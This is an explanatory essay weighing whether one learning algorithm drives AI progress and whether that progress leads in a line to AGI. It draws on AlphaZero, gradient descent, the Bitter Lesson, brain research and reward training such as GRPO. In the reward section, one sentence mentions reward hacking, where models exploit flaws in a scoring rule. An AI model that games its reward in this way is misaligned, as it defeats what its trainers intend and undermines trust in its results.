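# Does one general learning algorithm explain recent AI progress, and does that progress lead in a single line to AGI?

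## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do or learn the full range of human cognitive work. People who study AI disagree about how present systems relate to it. On the single-line view, AI progress is mainly growth in one general ability, and forecasters can measure the remaining distance to AGI on one scale. On the task-by-task view, it consists of many separate advances, each with its own pace and obstacles, so one program's victory at Go is weak evidence about when another could run a laboratory.

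Supporters of the single-line view often argue that engineers make programs that play chess, write essays and draw pictures by applying one kind of learning algorithm to different tasks and data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have each proposed a version of this idea. A short statement of it comes from an argument between an economist and a blogger in the summer of 2021.

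### The exchange between Acemoglu and Alexander

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has since won the Nobel prize, published an opinion piece in The Washington Post that July, *The AI we should fear is already here* (Acemoglu, 2021). He described AGI as the point at which machines reason and perform at human level or above in most activities, including those that take judgment, creativity and design. He argued that almost all progress to date had been on narrow tasks and had little to do with AGI. He was mainly concerned with the present and, according to MIT News's summary, wanted oversight of technologies that were already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic politics.

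Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within about a week in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that Acemoglu had listed harms AI does now and then concluded, without an argument connecting the two, that people should stop worrying about future superintelligence. Alexander quoted Acemoglu's sentence about narrow tasks but did not contest it, although it was the closest thing in Acemoglu's piece to a reason for that conclusion.

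One of Alexander's readers, Souf, objected that talk of rapid progress treats every advance in AI as a step along "some sort of line that ends in AGI", and called this sleight of hand. Souf asked why improvements to existing programs should lead to superintelligent AI, when Alexander himself had described it as a new class of actor. Alexander replied in a second post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, that he thought the path from here to AGI was "pretty straight".

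He gave two reasons. First, human brains closely resemble rat brains but are much bigger, which suggests that scaling up a basic working brain yields human intelligence. Second, existing systems such as AlphaGo (the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind) and GPT (OpenAI's series of text models) seemed to him to consist of "a blob of learning-ability", a plan for pointing the blob at a problem, and a lot of training data. He argued that OpenAI's programs could write, compose and draw because the company had pointed such a blob at writing, music and art and had large digital collections of each to train it on, not because three brilliant teams had worked in parallel.

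Alexander hedged this more than the phrase "pretty straight" suggests. He listed human advantages that the blob did not yet match: people get good at chess after a few thousand games, while programs need vastly more, and the human nervous system is good at extracting lessons from the physical world. Human motivation and attention puzzled him most. He thought matching them was the step most likely to need a real paradigm shift, and said progress might stall there.

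### The three parts, and the vocabulary of machine learning

Alexander's model has a learner, a task pointer and data. The learner, or learning algorithm, is the procedure that changes a system's internal numbers in response to data or reward. The task pointer is whatever determines which task the system works on. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a good worked example because *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole procedure in a few pages.

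At the centre of AlphaZero is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it. These numbers are the weights, and they hold everything the network has learned. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position *s*, coded as numbers, and gives back two things: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end, where −1 means a loss and +1 a win. With θ standing for the weights, this is

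(*p*, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*).

At the start the weights are random and the play is correspondingly bad. Training is the process of changing them. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a search. The search simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the current network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it visits each move supplies a second, better considered set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules supply a result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. The learner then works out one number for how far off the network was:

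*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term grows with the gap between the predicted result and the real one. The second is smallest when the network's initial move probabilities match those the search reached by looking ahead. The third, scaled by a constant *c*, discourages very large weights. The learner shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *l*, and the next games use the new weights. Silver and colleagues made 700,000 such updates, each on a batch of 4,096 examples.

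In Alexander's terms, the learner is this loop of play, search and adjustment. The pointer is the rules of the game and the score for winning, drawing or losing, and the data are games the program generates for itself. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and an algorithm adjusts it toward whatever earned more reward.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, start with a different kind of training. In this broadest phase, called pre-training, the learning algorithm goes through enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights so that the network better predicts each next piece. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the piece that comes next. Developers then train the model further, often using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Users direct the finished model with a prompt, which does not change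 the weights. A prompt is ordinary text, such as a question or an instruction, sometimes with examples.

"Pointing" therefore covers two different acts. The rules and scoring of chess steered AlphaZero while it was learning, whereas a prompt steers a model after training and works only as well as that training allows. Pointing may also be harder than Alexander's phrasing implies. On the Astral Codex Ten comments page, a reader who had worked at an AI startup objected that "figured out how to direct it" leaves out most of the work. Outside games, the reader said, cleaning up data makes up more than 90% of the work and builds human assumptions about the problem into the system. That is one person's experience from 2021, but if it holds widely, the learning algorithm explains less of the progress.

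### The learner and what it produces

Alexander also wanted to answer people who dismiss AI as "just an algorithm". He thought they were picturing something like a formula that scores prisoners for parole, which is so narrow that asking it to play chess makes no sense. A trained Go program is similarly narrow, but the procedure that produced it is broader, because DeepMind could run it again on chess and on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Alexander noted that this procedure could not have learned to invent rockets, since rocket design is not a board game in which a program can play itself and observe its mistakes. He first called the procedure "Learner" and the resulting Go program "Strategy", but dropped both names when he revised the post.

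A commenter had told him that they were confusing. The commenter thought the two were structurally the same, since Strategy has everything it needs to go on learning and Learner is already a strategy, though a poor one. On this view, there are never two separate algorithms unless backpropagation (the calculation that finds how each weight should change) counts as part of Learner, which the commenter thought uninteresting.

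The commenter is right about the network. Silver and colleagues kept a single network and updated it continually, so there was no point at which a separate learner produced a finished player. But backpropagation still matters to the question of how general the method is. DeepMind reused the training procedure from Go for chess, including the self-play, the search, the error formula and the rule for updating weights, but did not reuse the Go weights. The useful distinction is therefore between a procedure and a set of weights, and a half-trained network is a weak trained model, not a learner. This distinction is a little blurred in AlphaZero's case, because the search that helps to train the network also helps it to choose moves in real matches.

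### Three claims that people run together

The statement that "one thing" lies behind AI progress can mean any of the following:

1. **One procedure.** The same learning procedure works on many tasks.
2. **One model.** A single trained model, with one set of weights, does many tasks.
3. **One ability.** Skills at different tasks improve together because a single general ability is growing.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that one learning procedure can master several games, but no evidence that a single model can. Silver and colleagues used the same settings and network design for chess, shogi and Go, except for the coding of each game's board and moves and a noise level scaled to the typical number of legal moves. In chess, the program overtook Stockfish, the champion engine of 2016, after four hours of training, and then played a 100-game match against it without losing a game. In shogi,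 it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. However, the researchers trained "a separate instance" for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that AlphaZero's results hint at general intelligence, but that it is more accurate to speak of three almost identical systems that became three specialists, since the network trained for Go cannot play chess.

Language models come much closer to one model. The same weights can produce a chess move, a proof or a sonnet, depending on the prompt. But a single model may still not rely on a single underlying ability, as tests on Go show. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, tested general models on 1,000 Go positions, counting a move as correct if a strong Go engine listed it among its candidates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tried, scored 34.3%, while a specialised program that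 imitates beginners scored 67.4%. The general models did well at mathematics and coding, but little of that skill carried over to Go.

Ma and colleagues then trained an open language model, Qwen2.5, on about ten million Go positions annotated by the engine, mixed with worked reasoning in mathematics and code. This raised its accuracy from under 2% to between 60% and 70%. Reinforcement learning on Go then raised the larger version's accuracy to 88.6%, just above that of a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals. When they left out the annotated positions and applied reinforcement learning directly to models already good at general reasoning, accuracy never reached the beginner's level.

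They also tested how the Go data affected other skills by holding the reasoning data fixed and varying the number of Go positions from zero to ten million. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 97.0 to 97.4, and the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 61.9 to 60.6. So a single model learned a new skill while its old skills stayed about the same. Engineers who added a hundred skills this way would have a very versatile model, but its versatility would not be evidence that a general ability had grown.

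Results from chess and poker also separate the two claims. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading general models of February 2026 play one another through text alone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess with a rating of 1325, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fourth with 933, a gap at which the stronger player should take about nine points in ten. At two-player poker, GPT-5.2 won by a clear margin, while Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall and finished eighth of ten. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues concluded that the models differed sharply in strength within each game, but that strength was "not consistent across games".

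This result counts against the simplest version of the one-ability claim, in which a single number would rank the models in the same order on every task. It doesn't refute the claim altogether, because some common factor may well contribute to performance across games. The Gemini models that led at chess also led at Werewolf, a conversational game of bluffing and accusation, and GPT-5.2 beat the smaller GPT-5 mini at both chess and poker. The one-ability claim is also about whether skills rise together from one generation of models to the next, which a tournament held at one date cannot show.

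### What a single line toward AGI asserts

Alexander's evidence from OpenAI and DeepMind mostly concerns a single learning procedure, not a single trained model. The OpenAI programs that wrote, composed and drew in 2021 were separate trained models, much like the three AlphaZeros. His forecast was also about procedures. He expected learners that could master only Go to give way to learners that could master any board game, then video games, then writing and art (where he placed the field in 2021), then whole careers, and finally acting in the world in pursuit of long-term goals.

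The claim that progress leads in a single line to AGI is stronger than the claim that there has been a sequence of this kind. It requires that the steps lie on one scale, that progress along the scale is regular enough to extrapolate, and that AGI lies further along it. Commenters who doubted this offered analogies, such as a medieval engineer predicting nuclear weapons from improvements in gunpowder.

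Forecasters care about the line because they can extend it from past progress to a date for AGI. When Souf asked for grounds to expect AGI within 50 years, Alexander pointed to the research group AI Impacts. He said the group estimates how capable computers were in 1980, 1990 and so on, draws a line through the estimates, marks where humans fall on the same measure, and sees when the line reaches that level. This usually gave a date around the middle of the 21st century. He conceded that "capable" is very hard to define and that the argument would not convince a sceptic, and he settled for roughly even odds of AGI by 2100.

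How close AI seems to AGI depends heavily on the scale used. The reader who had complained about data cleaning proposed ranking AI by how messy a problem it can handle, with a programmer's daily work at the top. On that scale, playing games was 5–10% of the way to AGI and generating text and images was 40–60%, which put AGI centuries away. Later progress counts against that estimate. According to MIT News, Acemoglu himself told The Washington Post in 2026 that AI had accelerated around the turn of the year, and that agentic models, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive work.

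Acemoglu still does not think those gains bring AI most of the way. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI does not yet do hard tasks well, and quoted him as saying that truly huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". An economist who accepts the single-line view can count better coding as progress toward those productivity gains, while one who takes the task-by-task view needs separate evidence that AI is improving at each kind of hard task.

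## The learning algorithm: what stays the same between tasks

AlphaZero, image generators and the models behind chatbots all got their weights from the same short routine, a training step repeated an enormous number of times. Looking at a single step is the easiest way to judge the claim that one procedure lies behind many AI systems.

### One training step

First the network makes a prediction. The loss, a single number like AlphaZero's *l*, measures how far off the prediction was. The computer then works out the gradient: for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it changes every weight by the rule

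new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, a small number that engineers usually choose, sets how far it moves.

A model with one weight shows how the rule works. The model multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, and the loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the right answer. The gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, the error times the input. Training starts from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.1, on the example *x* = 2, *y* = 6. The model predicts 0, which is 6 too low, so the gradient is −6 × 2 = −12 and the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−12) = 1.2. The table continues this for three steps, then restarts from *w* = 0 with −4 as the right answer.

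| Example | *w* before | Prediction | Loss | Gradient | *w* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 2, *y* = 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 | −12 | 1.2 |
| | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.48 | −7.2 | 1.92 |
| | 1.92 | 3.84 | 2.33 | −4.32 | 2.352 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −0.8 |
| | −0.8 | −1.6 | 2.88 | 4.8 | −1.28 |
| | −1.28 | −2.56 | 1.04 | 2.88 | −1.568 |

When the right answer is 6, the weight rises toward 3, since 3 × 2 = 6. When it is −4, the weight falls toward −2. In both cases, each step closes 40% of the remaining distance. The values 3 and −2 come from the examples, not the rule, and in this sense one learning algorithm can produce different skills.

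The toy model also shows the limits of the rule on its own. If a trainer brings the weight to 3 and then trains only on the other example, the weight ends at −2 and the model loses the old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on both examples together leaves the weight at 0.5, which gives the wrong answer to both. How the data are coded also matters. The example *x* = 20, *y* = 60 still requires a weight of 3, but with the same step size the first update moves the weight to 120 and the second to −4,560, so somebody has to rescale the input or choose a smaller step.

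Large networks have billions of weights, and backpropagation finds the gradient for all of them in one backward pass. The loss differs between systems. For a language model in pre-training, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. Engineers usually refine the update rule, for instance by averaging recent gradients, but they keep its form.

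This simple update rule may not explain most of a network's success. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point to experiments in which networks did well on new data even though researchers had found the weights without using gradients. They conclude that a network's design does more than the update rule to make good solutions easy to find. If they are right, the part of the learner that changes least between tasks does not explain most of its success, and the case for one general algorithm depends heavily on how much of the rest engineers have to redo for each task.

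### What designers change from one domain to another

The most visible choice is the architecture, the form of the function that the weights go into. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights to every patch of an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one corner. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, assumes less about the data. It splits its input into pieces and computes, for each piece, how much every other piece should count.

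Diffusion, a common method for generating images, often appears in the same list, although it is more a training task and a way of producing output than an architecture. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly. The network can be convolutional or a transformer.

Designers also decide how to turn the input into numbers, whether to add a search like AlphaZero's, and how to set quantities such as the step size.

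Architectures have converged more than anything else on this list. Goldblum and colleagues trace the change from methods that engineers built for one kind of data, such as a 2005 method that used hand-designed features to recognise objects in pictures. Convolutional networks replaced such methods, as did recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. By 2024 transformers could handle all the tasks that Goldblum and colleagues listed, but the convergence was still incomplete. A small convolutional network called GoogLeNet beat a large vision transformer on small collections of images and lost to it on a large one. Goldblum and colleagues blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, and the blend did about as well as the better network at each dataset size. They take this as evidence that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions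 could remove the need for an engineer to choose between the two.

Input encoding has become less of an obstacle for tasks that people can put into words. AlphaZero needed a separate encoding for each game, whereas the general models in *Game Arena* received all their games as text. Those models still played chess far below AlphaZero's level, so a common format was not yet enough to match a specialist system.

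Search has stayed more tied to particular domains, because a program can look ahead only if it can predict what each move leads to. The rules of Go make this possible, and a proof checker can do the same in mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that outside such fields, a system would first have to learn how the world responds and then use what it had learned to plan. He thinks AI cannot yet do this.

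Tuning is the hardest of these to judge, since engineers seldom report how much of it they do. AlphaZero used nearly identical settings for three games, which suggests that it needed little retuning, but board games resemble one another. In principle a computer could take over the choice of model. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who tests each of 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. They acknowledge that nobody could train that many models in practice, but the calculation shows that choosing a design takes little information. They also mention that another team fitted a near state-of-the-art vision model into 280 characters of code. Sutton would go further and have the system set its own step sizes. Amii's *The OaK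 Architecture* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, describes a design, still a research plan, in which the system learns a separate step size for every weight.

### The Bitter Lesson and the Big Blob of Compute

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) explains why designs might converge in this way. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. This helps at first, but eventually it stops helping, and a competitor with a more general method and much more computation overtakes them.

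His cases come from several fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course about 20 years later, and also learned through self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped describing objects by edges and cylinders and turned to neural networks.

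This record supports general methods but does not single out one learning algorithm. Sutton names two methods that scale, search and learning, and notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory, which also depended on special hardware. His vision example also keeps some built-in knowledge, because convolution is an assumption about images. On the 2026 podcast he added that the lesson does not favour simple algorithms. "You need fancy algorithms", he said, provided they scale with computation.

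Dario Amodei reached a similar view from inside the industry. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei described a document he had written in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter much. As he recalled them, there were seven:

1. The amount of raw computation.
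2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and their distribution, which has to be broad.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward for reaching a goal.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which serves the same purpose of numerical stability.

He ran the last two together as "normalization or conditioning", and the runaway weight in the toy example shows why they are needed, since a learner whose numbers grow out of control learns nothing, whatever the task. He said he still holds the hypothesis and has seen very little that conflicts with it. He reported that performance on a wide variety of tasks now improves steadily with more reinforcement learning, as it did with more pre-training. Amodei runs a company whose plans depend on this being true, but other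 developers have published curves showing similar improvement on mathematics contests.

Two items on Amodei's list leave a lot of room for work on particular tasks, because somebody has to collect suitable data for each domain and find an objective that rewards the right thing. Patel asked him why, if models can learn so generally, companies build separate training environments to teach them to use a web browser or the messaging program Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. A model that trains on enough different tasks begins to generalise, he argued, so developers do not need to cover every skill, just as they did not try to show GPT-2 every possible sentence. Even if he is right, engineers still do work for particular domains, though less of it is in the design of the network and more is in data and rewards.

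### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not think large language models support *The Bitter Lesson*, though people often cite it as a reason to build ever larger ones. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson at all, because they use a great deal of human knowledge as well as massive computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook handmade chess programs. By the 2026 podcast he was calling language models a positive example of the lesson because they let developers scale up so far, but also a negative one because the internet is finite.

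Sutton is the most prominent advocate of general methods, but part of his objection is that the field's standard learning algorithm needs substantial repair. A language model's weights stop changing when its developers release it, and he thinks a system that no longer learns from what happens to it lacks a central part of intelligence. Leaving the update rule on would not fix this, because new examples would overwrite old knowledge, as in the one-weight model. He would give each weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move and old knowledge survives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because following gradients alone is slow and uses up the variety a network starts with.

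Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Pre-training gives it sensible first attempts, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them, as it had with the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that in practice it always has. He also said that working out the consequences of given assumptions, as in mathematics, is a different problem from learning how the physical world behaves. The Olympiad result is still awkward for his argument, because the models began with human text and then improved through trial and error, which is the combination he expects to fail.

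In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the linguist Anna Rogers (2026) doubts that the lesson applies to language. Rogers points out that a game program can generate all the information it needs by playing, whereas much of what a language model has to model is human knowledge. Developers can produce synthetic examples of a format, such as a summary, but they cannot make up the facts that go into it. Even the most general learner would need people's contributions for subjects of that kind.

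### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mathematicians have an older objection to any universal learner. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on examples it has not seen, which for yes-or-no questions means 50% accuracy.

For example, three objects that are each labeled "yes" or "no" have eight possible sets of labels. If a learner sees that the first two labels are "yes", two of the eight sets still fit, one with "yes" for the third object and one with "no". If all eight sets are equally likely, a learner that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that predicts the opposite. A related theorem states that for every learner, there is some task on which it will probably fail and another learner would succeed. People have often concluded from this that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

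Goldblum and colleagues reply that Wolpert's theorem averages over the wrong set of problems. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. Nearly all strings are like the coin flips. At most a fraction 2<sup>1−*k*</sup> of them have a program *k* or more bits shorter than the string itself, so at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data compress well, which Goldblum and colleagues confirmed by using trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields.

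They then tested whether networks favor regular patterns even in domains they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The columns of a table have no spatial order, so the network's built-in assumptions were wrong for the task, yet it classified new rows well. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and it fell faster in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

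The theorem's impossibility result holds only in a world without regularities, so it is not a good argument against general learners. But this doesn't show that any existing learner is general enough. The tables experiment shows that a network designed for pictures can learn from other data, but not that it matches the best method for tables. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they miss some simple rules that require more steps. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers helps, because each additional word adds another round of computation, but the length of text the model can handle still limits the total.

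### The brain as a proof that one learner is enough

Alexander's argument from rat and human brains avoids these questions. If the brain is one learning algorithm repeated many times, then a single algorithm is enough for general intelligence, because people are generally intelligent.

The idea draws on a 1978 proposal by the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, works in a similar way in every region. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. He thought a region's function depends on what it connects to. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, he relied partly on cell counts that had found about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of tissue wherever researchers looked. The technologist Jeff Hawkins later credited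 Mountcastle with discovering a "common algorithm", but Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* notes that Mountcastle had claimed only a similar kind of processing.

Later anatomy has weakened even the modest version. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, a 2022 study of apes and humans, reports that the primate visual cortex was an exception from the start, with about 270 neurons per cylinder, and that recent work has not supported uniformity across the rest of the cortex. Mountcastle himself wrote in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997) that modules are alike within one large division of the brain but may differ between divisions in their cell types, connections and mode of processing. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* defends a repeated circuit only for the sensory cortex, because there is good evidence that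 the frontal cortex computes differently. This is a large exception for anyone who wants to use the brain as a model of general intelligence, because the frontal cortex is very important to planning.

Experiments on ferrets provide the most striking evidence for a shared algorithm. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, cut off the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound signals to the cortex in newborn animals. Fibres from the eye grew in, and the auditory cortex developed with visual input. Many of its cells came to respond best to lines at a particular angle, as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex. They also formed a map in which neighbouring cells preferred similar angles, but it was cruder than the map in visual cortex. The points where all the angles meet were about a quarter as dense (1.1 per square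 millimetre against 4.5), and the long-range connections were intermediate between the normal visual and auditory patterns.

Further tests showed that the animals could use this tissue to see. When researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex in a trained ferret, its ability to detect light on that side fell sharply, while its ability to detect sound did not. But Mriganka Sur, who led the work, said in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that experience does not "write on a blank slate". The article attributed the rewired cortex's poorer performance to limits set by the genes.

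*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) would reduce the claim much further. Makin and Krakauer accept that a region has taken on a new role only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation, and thereby changes what the animal can do. They argue that the ferrets do not clearly meet this standard. The ferrets had to tell a light from a sound, which needs only generic signal detection and not the map of angles. Early visual and auditory areas also have similar wiring to begin with, and nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex would have done as well. The behavioural evidence is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because the ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones through the rewired pathway, though with less acuity than through normal sight.

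Evidence from brain injury supports Makin and Krakauer more directly. Most infants who have a stroke around birth have lifelong disabilities, even though they have plenty of healthy cortex and years to train it. If any part of the young cortex could learn any function, they should recover well. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they process it in the matching areas on the right, which already take part in language in healthy people. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex strengthens abilities it already has and doesn't take on arbitrary new functions at any age.

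Their explanation of the ferrets still partly supports the one-learner view. They suggest, as Sur's group had, that the early sensory areas perform a common operation on whatever signals arrive. This is close to Mountcastle's proposal, but limited to part of the cortex. It makes a single learner for sight, sound and touch plausible, but offers little evidence about planning or language.

The cortex is also only part of the brain. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events, the cerebellum helps to coordinate movement, and older structures supply hunger, fear and reward. These older structures contribute to motivation, which Alexander thought was the human advantage most likely to need a new paradigm. So even if the cortex were uniform, that would not show that a general learner is enough without the other parts. A machine may not need the same parts, though, because there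 may be ways of building intelligence other than the one evolution found.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei says that language models start as random weights, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. On this view, a model that starts blank can still acquire human skills, but it has to learn from its training data much of what people inherit. This may partly explain why models need trillions of words and children do not.

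## Objectives, rewards and prompts: how a learner is directed at a task

The update rule lowers whatever loss engineers choose, so that choice largely determines what a network learns to do. Engineers can train the network to predict text, imitate good examples or maximize a reward. After training, users direct it with prompts.

### Prediction and imitation

For next-token prediction, the input is a large body of text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network guesses each token from those before it, and the loss adds up −log *p* over all the guesses. For a text of *T* tokens, this is

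*L*(θ) = −Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>; θ)

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token in position *t* and *P* is the probability that a network with weights θ gave it. Engineers call this the cross-entropy loss. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

The formula doesn't specify a task, so what the network learns to do depends largely on the choice of text. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The loss measures only how likely a text is, so if most web pages answer a question wrongly, the network lowers its loss by giving the wrong answer a high probability.

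Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with answers worth copying. Training adjusts the pre-trained weights so that the model answers in the style of the examples. Somebody has to produce those examples, and their quality limits the result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better methods that no person would have written down.

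### Reward

To train with reward, engineers supply prompts and a rule for scoring responses, but no answers to copy. The quantity they maximise is the expected reward,

*J*(θ) = E<sub>*x*∼*D*, *y*∼π<sub>θ</sub>(·|*x*)</sub> [*r*(*x*, *y*)].

Here *x* is a prompt from the collection *D*, *y* is a response from the model π<sub>θ</sub>, *r* is the score, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. Engineers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty protects the model's fluency and makes it harder for the model to exploit flaws in the scoring rule, which researchers call reward hacking.

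Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple reward. They gave a pre-trained model questions with known answers and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without scoring the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown examples of either.

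But this model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in stages. After imitating a few thousand conversational examples, R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one test) but solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning on reasoning brought the AIME score back up to 74.0%. A final round that also rewarded helpful answers raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score barely changed. Each stage mostly improved what its objective measured. If any kind of training raised a single general ability, the scores would have risen more evenly.

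### Eight attempts at one question

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt with the group. An attempt's advantage is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The learner then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

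| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The signal is strongest when four succeed. The advantages of the correct attempts then add up to 4, compared with 3.46 for two successes and 2.65 for one.

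### When every attempt fails

GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward can therefore only train a model on tasks it already sometimes solves. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation word for word. One model, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. At these starting rates, about a quarter of the first model's groups of eight responses would contain at least one success, compared with about one in 25 of the smaller model's.

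Such failures are common on hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the larger the share of problems with no correct attempt, the worse the model's relative performance (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation probably arises partly because weaker models fail at more problems.

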